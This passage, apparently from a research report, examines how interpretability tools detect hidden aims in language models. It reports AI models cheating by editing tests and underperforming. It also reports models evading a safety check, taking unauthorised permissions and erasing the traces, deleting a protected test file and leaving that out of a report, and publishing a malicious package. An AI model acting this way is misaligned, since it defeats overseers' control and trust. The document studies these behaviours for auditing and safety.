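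To find out why, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They put 44 questions to the model before and after fine-tuning, and calculated how much each feature had changed:

Δᵢ = (average of fᵢ after fine-tuning) − (average of fᵢ before)

The researchers steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that had increased the most. They then chose the ten that controlled malicious answers most strongly while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

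The most powerful of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature. In web text it fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it fires on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. Raising it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and lowering it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm, including one that fires on long satirical passages of terrible advice.

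Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other traits. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini provides some independent support. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

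Later work supports this explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in four open-weight models. Steering with single features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could bring misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona from a model before any harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning does not have to create it.

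Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the feature whose activity fell the most. This feature fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring its activity brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. It resembles the Claude 3 Sonnet feature whose suppression made the model call itself a person.

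The misalignment was also easy to train away. Wang and colleagues took the model that had learned from insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code. Afterward, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single borderline case. Training for the same length on good health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The researchers warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

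### An early warning

The toxic persona feature sometimes reveals a problem before the model's answers do. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the feature became clearly more active, but none of the models' answers to the 44 questions were misaligned. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

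The researchers also trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by changing the tests its code had to pass. It too gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a model that hadn't learned to cheat. Other evaluations then showed that the cheating model was more deceptive. For example, it was more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it didn't have.

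The toxic persona feature was a warning sign in this case but not the cause, since raising it did not increase false answers of this kind. Raising a different feature, which fires on conversations where one character deceives another, did increase them. Steering a deception feature worked better here than in the Secret Agenda game, where it mostly failed to affect the lies. However, the researchers describe only the effect of raising the feature, so it may not be what made the cheating model deceptive.

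### A character or a goal?

The toxic persona feature ranks higher on the four-claim scale than any of the deception features. It represents a recognisable type of character. There is good evidence that it helps cause malicious answers, because lowering it makes these answers less common in models that produce them without steering. It also affects answers on many subjects, as one would expect of a stable aim.

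But playing a character is different from pursuing a goal. The model gains nothing by telling a stranger to rob a bank, and most of the 44 questions ask for advice or opinions, so they can hardly show whether the model was working towards some outcome. Different features also affect different kinds of bad behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour that Wang and colleagues found in any of the fine-tuned models. These results are consistent with a model that plays a villain but has no plan of its own.

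A follow-up by Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, gives another reason for caution. The features that change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour. To find likely causes, the researchers used a version of attribution, the method that Templeton and colleagues had tried on the basketball question. They took pairs of answers to the same prompt, one acceptable and one not, and scored each feature on both:

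score = −(g · dᵢ) × ((x − x̄) · dᵢ)

This time g is the gradient of the loss, which measures how improbable the answer is, and the feature's strength is compared with its average over many prompts. A feature scores highly if it is unusually strong on the prompt and strengthening it makes the answer more likely. For example, a feature 5 units above its average with a gradient of −0.1 scores 0.5, while one 1 unit above its average with a gradient of −2 scores 2. The researchers then ranked features by the difference between their scores on the two answers.

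They tried this on a model with emergent misalignment and on another that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, more of the top 100 features affected the behaviour than when they chose features by the size of the change. The same feature ranked first for both models, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%. It fires on heated political commentary, and steering with it produces aggressive answers full of extreme rhetoric. Because it can make a model both malicious and too agreeable, it seems to represent a style of writing more than an aim.

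### SAE tools against other tools

AuditBench allows a fairer comparison, because it tests the same auditor with different tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, some try to make users emotionally attached to them, and some cheat on impossible coding problems. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it and half from sample conversations. All of them then went through either a weaker or a stronger form of training not to confess.

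The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool has another model write the beginnings of many different texts, which the audited model continues as plain text rather than as an assistant. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

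The SAE tool gave the agent the labels of the strongest features on 50 general prompts, leaving out those that were about grammar or incoherent. The tool helped little on any type of model. Steering models towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have.

Features did help with models that are sceptical of AI regulation. On one of them, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE tool, and 14 or 15 with each of three other tools. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, so the agent asked the model about AI policy and learned its attitude from the answers. A model biased in favour of regulation would probably have activated many of the same features.

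Sometimes the agent had the right clue and didn't understand it. For the models that cheat at coding, for example, one feature was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested whether the models were writing the expected answers into their code. A more capable agent might have made the connection.

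Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had slightly better results with SAEs. They trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. The secret was a word such as "gold", an encoded instruction or the user's gender. An AI auditor then had to guess it, with the help of features that the researchers selected by this score:

score = (average strength of the feature) × log(1 / share of tokens on which it fires)

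The logarithm gives rare features more weight. It multiplies the strength of a feature that fires on 10% of all tokens by 2.3, and the strength of one that fires on 0.01% by 9.2.

The features usually helped the auditor. The same information from the model before fine-tuning mostly didn't, so the features reflected something that training had added. But beginning the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and letting it continue worked better. This approach, and a similar one in which the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, succeeded over 90% of the time when the secret was the encoded instruction or the user's gender.

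The researchers also noticed that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. In that case, its activations may contain nothing about the secret. The same could be true of a goal, so a model's response to a question about its goals may be a poor place to look for features that represent them.

Researchers can also use SAEs to compare two models by their answers alone. They run the answers through a separate model with an SAE and look for features that fire more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that this method did about as well as asking a language model to describe the differences, though the language model's descriptions were more useful for understanding behaviour. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the language model reported unethical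 and dangerous advice, while one of the SAE's findings was about connecting words in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. Both methods missed one model's hidden assumption that the user was female, because the model never expressed it in the answers examined.

### Aims that nobody planted

Researchers planted most of these behaviours through short training on a narrow set of examples, which probably makes the behaviours easier to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues summarise *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) as showing that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an early version of their study, where the training data for two of the secrets contained no unrelated conversations. The models' activations became biased towards the secrets, and the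 internal methods worked unrealistically well on the secret words. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated text.

How a behaviour was trained into a model also affects how easily tools can expose it. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports the same pattern for a method that doesn't use SAEs, with large improvements on the models trained on documents and almost none on the others. An unintended aim would more likely come from examples and rewards than from thousands of documents describing it, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often tools would expose one.

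Comparing features before and after training would be harder too. OpenAI's two models differed only by a brief fine-tuning, and the malice was one of the biggest changes. Longer training on many tasks changes much more, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect that ranking features by how much they changed would find even fewer of the causes. Wang and colleagues add that an ordinary SAE may no longer suit a model after extensive training. If an aim arose during pretraining, there might be no earlier version that lacked it and was similar enough to compare.

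Auditors of ordinary models also don't know whether there is anything to find. The AuditBench agent worked on a target known to have a planted behaviour, and its nine wrong guesses had no consequences. In a real audit, each wrong guess would be a false accusation or at least a waste of time. Wang and colleagues knew which behaviour they wanted to explain and used it to choose their features. To check how much this mattered, they also ranked features using only the fine-tuning examples, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100 out of 2.1 million, so someone who read those 100 descriptions might have become suspicious. To confirm that these features caused harm, they would still have needed a test for the right kind of harm.

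Emergent misalignment gives some reason for optimism, because features helped to explain a broad malice that was not in the training examples, which contained bad advice or insecure code. But that malice drew on a character already common in fiction and on the web. An aim with no such precedent in the training text might not have a feature that anyone would recognise. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that secrets developed through longer and more varied training may be spread more widely through a model's activity, which would make them harder to find with any of these tools.

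## What have features shown in safety audits of frontier models?

Anthropic has used SAE features to examine its own models before release, including models that nobody had deliberately given a hidden aim. Suppressing features related to fakery and fiction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave slightly worse in some safety tests. In early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, features for concealment, manipulation and guilt became active while the model broke rules, sometimes when its text mentioned none of these things. However, strengthening one of the features for risky behaviour made the model refuse to continue. The activity during rule-breaking is some of the best evidence that features can reflect what a model is doing as well as what it is reading about, but it doesn't show that either model had a deceptive aim. To find out what a model represents but does not write, Anthropic now relies more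 on newer tools that turn activations into text.

### Good behaviour under suspicion

Safety tests often use honeypots, which are invented situations where a model could misbehave and apparently get away with it. Good behaviour in a honeypot is less reassuring if the model recognises that the situation is invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of its answers to 100 such prompts, but over 80% of those answers included a statement that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for this model investigates whether this suspicion helps explain the good behaviour.

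The researchers compared feature activity in an early version of the model and in the final one. On the honeypots, the ten features whose activity increased most included ones they labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". Features for fiction and for discussions of AI safety also became more active on other tests. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increases. However, the same top ten included features for word fragments, document formatting and the ends of polite requests, and the researchers chose which features to pursue.

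They then suppressed, one at a time, ten features of this kind and four directions built from pairs of contrasting prompts. Each intervention made the model mention testing less often, and some also led to misaligned actions, on up to 8 or 9% of the prompts. Steering with ten random features had a smaller effect on how often the model mentioned testing and never caused a misaligned action, so the misbehaviour was not just the result of disturbing the model.

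The effect was modest compared with the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts without any steering. In a test about sabotaging research, suppression caused misbehaviour in at most a few of 50 cases, and in a test about financial crime it caused none. Suspicion seems to account for some, but not most, of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour.

In longer tests, where another model simulates the user and the environment, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature had one of the strongest effects. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to train a system on user data marked "do not use". With the feature suppressed, it used the data and stated that this broke the rules. Anthropic notes that in such cases the model went along with harmful instructions or gave in to tempting situations. It did not begin to pursue bad goals of its own, so suppressing the feature weakened a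 restraint and did not reveal a hidden goal.

It isn't clear what the restraint was. The feature also makes words such as "fraud" more likely, and many honeypots tempt the model to commit or conceal fraud. Suppressing the feature could make the model less alert to wrongdoing within the scenario as well as less suspicious of the scenario itself. The researchers think it unlikely that their directions mix suspicion with ethics, but they can't rule it out. They add that recognising a test might remind the model of its principles without involving any strategy.

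These features also explain little of what the model does without steering. The researchers sampled the early version, which misbehaved occasionally, ten times on each honeypot prompt. Among the answers that didn't mention testing, the features predicted which ones were misaligned only slightly better than chance.

### Rule-breaking in Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026, Anthropic was using features to search for misbehaviour during training, as its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes. The company gave this model only to selected partners, largely because of the model's hacking skills. The researchers took a version of the model from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through it. In some cases they used attribution to find the features that mattered most to an output. For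 monitoring, they listed concepts in advance, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and used pairs of contrasting examples to find matching features.

The researchers regularly sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers discarded groups where a feature had activated for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about manipulation or writing a story about it. They then read the most worrying cases themselves.

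The sorting step shows that these features alone did not distinguish manipulating from reading about manipulation, so a person or another model had to read the transcript. The researchers never trained the model directly on feature activity. Such training might have taught it to misbehave without activating the features.

The table lists some of the episodes, all from early versions of the model. Several come from Anthropic's internal use of the model or from closer investigations rather than from the monitoring.

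| What the model did | Features that fired | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Planned a way around a safety check that had blocked a forbidden setting | Evasion, secrecy, policy violation | Agreed that the block was right, and did not mention evasion or secrecy in its plan |
| Gained permissions it wasn't supposed to have, then erased the traces | Malware, strategic manipulation, concealed or deceptive actions | Called its approach "sneaky", but explained the erasure as tidiness |
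| Submitted an answer that it had seen by accident, against instructions | Cheating, avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation | Reasoned openly about not looking implausibly accurate |
| Deleted a test file that it had instructions not to modify | Self-aware rule breaking | Argued that removing a file is different from modifying it, and left the deletion out of its report |
| Emptied some files because it had no tool for deleting them | Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing | Planned to overwrite the files with nothing |

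In the transcript with the accidental answer, no worrying features were active when the model wrote the overly broad search that revealed the answer. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly. This would be expected if the model represented its own act as cheating. But the model also began to write about how to avoid suspicion, so some of the features may have been responding to that text.

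The blocked setting avoids this problem because features for evasion and secrecy fired on an ordinary-looking comment, so they were apparently responding to what the plan would do and not just to its wording. This supports the claim that a model can represent its present act as evasive, which the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments could not establish. But it does not show bad intent. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting around a check, not a judgement that doing so was wrong, and another tool described the model as treating its workaround as legitimate.

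The guilt feature fired on a fairly harmless act. The deletion tool was missing because of a mistake in the training task, and emptying the files was a valid solution. Anthropic was nonetheless concerned that rewarding a model for something it represents as wrong could teach it to break rules more generally, much as GPT-4o became malicious after training on bad advice.

### Features that hold a model back

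A feature that represents wrongdoing may inhibit it rather than cause it. For example, a harm feature led Claude 3 Sonnet to refuse to explain how to make methamphetamine. In another case, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task, but the user insisted that the model had done it before. The model then searched for credentials in places it had no permission to access. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search, so the researchers replayed the episode while steering with that feature.

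Suppressing the feature reduced the searching, because the model pursued the task by ordinary means and didn't consider the risky option. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused the task as unsafe. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misconduct more common, but at higher strengths the model mostly refused. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the act and a negative attitude towards it, so a small increase prompts the model to consider the act, while a large one triggers a refusal.

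If this is right, a developer who removed every feature with an alarming label might remove some that restrain the model. Anthropic says the pattern recurs but gives detailed steering results only for the risky-code feature, so it is unknown whether the guilt and concealment features encouraged or discouraged the behavior in the episodes above.

The researchers also studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. They tried steering with many SAE features, and with directions for emotions and personality traits that they had derived from contrasting examples instead of from the SAE. The reliable effects came from the emotion and personality directions. Steering towards peacefulness made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration or caution made them less common, probably because frustration and caution made the model stop and think. An auditor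 who looked only for features about harm would probably have missed these effects.

Features did little to explain where the misbehaviour came from either. A feature's effect often changed during training and had no clear link to how much the feature's activity had changed. Searching the training data for telltale phrases sometimes worked better.

### A motive that the SAE did not show

The tools also gave different results for the deleted test file. The model never mentioned grading while it worked, but descriptions from an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words, mentioned worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The descriptions referred to a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens. The SAE features showed that the model was breaking a rule, but none indicated that it was thinking about a grader.

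Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature. If so, the features showed the misbehaviour but not a possible reason for it. Alternatively, the verbalizer may have simply inferred a grader from the context, since the instructions said that most of the reward depended on passing tests. The researchers did not test whether awareness of a grader affected what the model did.

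To measure unspoken suspicion of being tested in Mythos Preview, the researchers used the verbalizer and a probe instead of the SAE features they had used for Sonnet 4.5. They found signs of suspicion in 7.6% of its turns in automated audits, and most of this suspicion was unspoken. In ordinary coding work inside the company, the verbalizer detected it in only 7 of about 2,700 turns. The probe agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, although both flagged some of the same transcripts.

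Suppressing three directions related to test awareness made Mythos Preview somewhat more willing to help with misuse, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. These directions came from contrasting prompts, so the result does not depend on SAE features.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Anthropic published the method behind its verbalizers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the SAE's list of features with a piece of text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V turns an activation x into a text t. The reconstructor R sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes this loss small:

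loss = average of ‖x − R(t)‖², where t is a text that V produces for x

It works in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. Both parts practise on these summaries, because untrained copies produce nonsense. The explained variance is then about 0.3 to 0.4.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. Reinforcement learning rewards those from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation most accurately.
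3. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's latest descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from readable language.

After training, the NLAs reached an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8. Like an SAE, an NLA needs no labelled examples of deception, but it isn't limited to a fixed dictionary of features. It can express a relation, such as "the grader will check this", that a list of active features might leave unclear.

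The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To check whether the two parts had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

An NLA can also be used for steering. A researcher edits the description t into t′ and adds a multiple of this difference to the model's activation:

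Δ = R(t′) − R(t)

In one experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers earned a penalty and steered the model with that edit, it gave odd numbers more often. Steering with a random direction had less effect. This is closer to a test of motive than most feature experiments, because the edit concerned the model's incentive rather than the number it should write. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

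### Unspoken suspicion and a hidden aim

Anthropic reports that NLAs found signs of suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, even though Claude never voiced any. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for real conversations on Claude's website.

These percentages are not the model's own estimates of the chance that it is in a test. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any one description mentioned a test. Even if the tool made a mistake on only one token in a thousand, it would flag

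1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

of transcripts by accident. The comparisons are more informative. Steering the model towards test awareness raised the measure, steering away lowered it, and rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. The tool also missed things. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it.

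The researchers also tried NLAs in the auditing game with the reward-seeking version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Anthropic, an AI auditor without access to the training data found the model's underlying motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts with NLAs, and in less than 3% with other tools. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them, which was exploiting reward models.

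This is a striking failure for SAEs because they missed the aim itself. But the NLA had an advantage, since its verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model and had already learned about the supposed flaws in reward models. Some of its descriptions may have come from what it had already learned instead of the activation. The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, while one that read a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but not reward models, so an auditor who examines only one layer could miss an aim.

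### Can the descriptions be trusted?

NLA outputs often contain false claims about the text a model is reading, and longer training did not make these errors less common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these patterns only for claims about the text, because no one can look up whether, for example, a model was really worried about its grader.

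The verbalizer might also reconstruct the nearby text and comment on it, without detecting anything the model had added. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test whose result this can't explain. The test uses models with a secret word that they hint at but never say. Three of these models, all copies of the same base model, received identical text. A verbalizer trained only on the original model gave three different answers, so the difference must have come from the activations. The verbalizer could not have learned the secrets in its own training, which also answers part of the worry about the auditing game.

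*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides further evidence from tests in which Qwen3-8B had to identify a writer's age group, native language or historical period. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the original text. However, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses results in which the explanations reflected the verbalizer's processing instead of that of the model under study. An alarming description therefore needs confirmation by another method.

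A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that simpler tools can detect but the model can't describe. NLAs are also slow. They write about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes them impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens or for monitoring a whole training run. SAE features take much less compute, so they could still be useful for deciding where to look.

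### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes acts recklessly for a user's benefit. Interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware of crossing a line as it does so. The finding for Mythos Preview was similar. Whether models have this awareness became a more pressing question when Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

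Anthropic examined three of the four incidents in depth. Its main interpretability tools were NLAs and the "template lens", not SAE features. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word, such as "probably".

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software site while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. The model explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these, NLA descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text did not. The template lens found signs of uncertainty in 11.6% of tokens when the model called its surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

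Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Some examples have a simpler reading. The description that a "real" payment page had loaded could just be about the page, rather than a belief about the internet.

The researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation when they asked the models whether they were doing harm. NLAs repeatedly indicated rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. But these answers were arguments for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification" may only summarise them. For an unreleased research model, the signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on. It did not reliably appear when the model stopped, but if there were only a few dozen such answers, the difference could easily be chance.

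Behavioural experiments gave clearer evidence. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged this about 1% of the time. The researchers then replayed the incident with edits to the transcript just before the model committed to its plan. With stronger evidence that the target was real, the model said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but did not act more cautiously. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet.

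This suggests a strong drive to finish the task, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned one. The researchers trust the models' written reasoning and answers more than the interpretability results, mainly because they have more experience with the former. Yet written reasoning can also mislead, and a reliable internal measure would be valuable when it does. One type of monitor that read the reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation.

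### Outside checks

Anthropic built the models, trained the tools and chose which episodes to publish. It describes the monitoring examples for Mythos Preview as a few of many, but does not say how often the same features were active in harmless transcripts or inactive during misconduct. The episodes therefore show what features can reveal, but they can't be used to estimate how reliably features do so.

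Anthropic agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and employees. It also published the Mythos 5 transcript. But the UK's AI Security Institute reportedly had no part in testing Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

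Other researchers can test the NLA method because Anthropic released the training code and NLAs for several open models. Checking the claims about guilt or concealment in Mythos Preview is harder, because it would require access to the model's activations and SAE, as well as transcripts selected by someone other than Anthropic.

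## How much of a model's activity do the features leave unexplained?

SAE features leave out a substantial part of a model's activity, and the missing part affects what the model writes. When OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Some of the missing activity probably represents concepts too rare for the SAE to have learned, which larger SAEs should recover. But another part hardly shrinks as SAEs grow, and nobody is sure what it contains. Finding no worrying feature is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the model represents nothing worrying.

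### Variance and prediction

The simplest measure of what an SAE misses is unexplained variance, the share of the variance in the model's activity that the SAE doesn't account for. For the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs it was up to 35%. One missing feature adds a lot to this figure if it is strong and common, but a thousand rare ones may add almost nothing, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of the model's concepts were missing.

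The other common measure is how much worse the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. Many papers convert the change in loss into a percentage:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

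The "loss with zeros" comes from replacing the whole activation with zeros. This wrecks the model's predictions, so even a poor SAE looks good against this baseline. The GPT-4 SAE that Gao and colleagues trained scored 98.2%. They prefer to estimate how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 does when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. For their SAE, this was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

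A made-up example shows how the same SAE can get both scores. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss to 15, and loss falls by about 11% with every tenfold increase in training compute.

| Loss recovered | Loss with reconstruction | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.30 | 0.004% |
| 98.2% | 2.23 | 11% |
| 99% | 2.13 | 28% |

A score of 90% would mean that the reconstruction had undone nearly all the benefit of large-scale training, because a good model's last small reductions in loss take the most compute. A given rise in loss is therefore more serious in a better model. Under the same rule, raising the loss by 0.2 is like cutting compute by a factor of 7 if the model's loss starts at 2.0, but by a factor of less than 3 if it starts at 4.0.

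Equivalent compute has limits too. It doesn't show which abilities suffer, and the GPT-4 figure doesn't mean that the features capture only 10% of the model. That figure also covers only one layer. Following features through the whole model would require inserting reconstructions at many layers, and the errors could add up.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still uses the GPT-4 figure as a standard example, and proposes adjusting the language model to suit the SAE. That can reduce the loss, but the features then describe a slightly different model. Explained variance has not obviously improved since 2024 either. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders reached 60 to 80% in 2026, but such figures are hard to compare because they depend on the model, the layer and how many features may be active at once.

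### Concepts too rare for the dictionary

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts had a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that activated most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote a label for each feature, and a person then judged whether any label specifically identified the concept.

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features in their largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. Smaller dictionaries missed more. For example, the dictionary with 1 million features had no counterpart to a group of earthquake features found near the San Francisco feature in a larger dictionary.

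How often a concept appears in text largely determined whether it had a feature. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common elements almost always had a feature, while those that the text rarely mentioned did not. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of a feature when its frequency was slightly below

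1 / (number of working features)

The largest SAE had about 12 million working features, so a concept needed to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens, or once in a hundred novels, to get its own feature. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working features. If learning each concept takes a fixed number of examples, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features.

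Lying, flattery and the desire for power are common subjects in ordinary text, so even small dictionaries have features for them. A more specific idea, such as hiding a deleted test from a grader, is much rarer. This fits Anthropic's suspicion that its SAE for Claude Mythos Preview was too small to include a feature for graders.

The text an SAE is trained on might matter as much as the size of its dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text much like Sonnet's own training text, so they could not tell whether a concept must be common in the model's training text for the SAE to learn a feature for it, or only in the SAE's. If it only needs to be common in the SAE's, researchers could find more of the features they care about by training SAEs on suitable transcripts. The Google DeepMind experiment with harmful requests gives this some support, since further training on conversations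 helped.

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. But someone who searched the labels for "New York City" would find nothing. A search could also miss a kind of deception that the dictionary represents only as a combination of harmless-looking features.

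Templeton and colleagues think they are quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in Sonnet. With their methods, finding all of them at every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet did. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* suggests that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

### A floor under the error

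Larger dictionaries would find rarer concepts, but they might not remove the error. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the results. With n features in the dictionary and k active on each token, it predicts

unexplained variance ≈ exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The number of features appears only in the first term, which shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. The second term stays the same unless k changes. With 128 active features, the formula gives the following values, the last two of which are for dictionaries far larger than any the researchers trained.

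| Features in the dictionary | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 28% |
| 16 million | 23% |
| 1 billion | 20% |
| 1 trillion | 18% |

If the trend continued, a dictionary with a trillion features would still leave nearly a fifth of the variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues had not been sure that the error should have a minimum above zero, but their formula fit much better when they included one. They suggest that activations may contain kinds of structure other than sparse features or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise, which an SAE can hardly compress.

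The error floor could also matter more in larger models. With k fixed, autoencoders trained on larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more features to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error less.

Allowing more active features lowers the error floor but makes the descriptions longer and harder to read. Low error is also not a goal in itself. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one feature each, by having a direction for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would list the model's activations without explaining them.

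### Splitting the error in two

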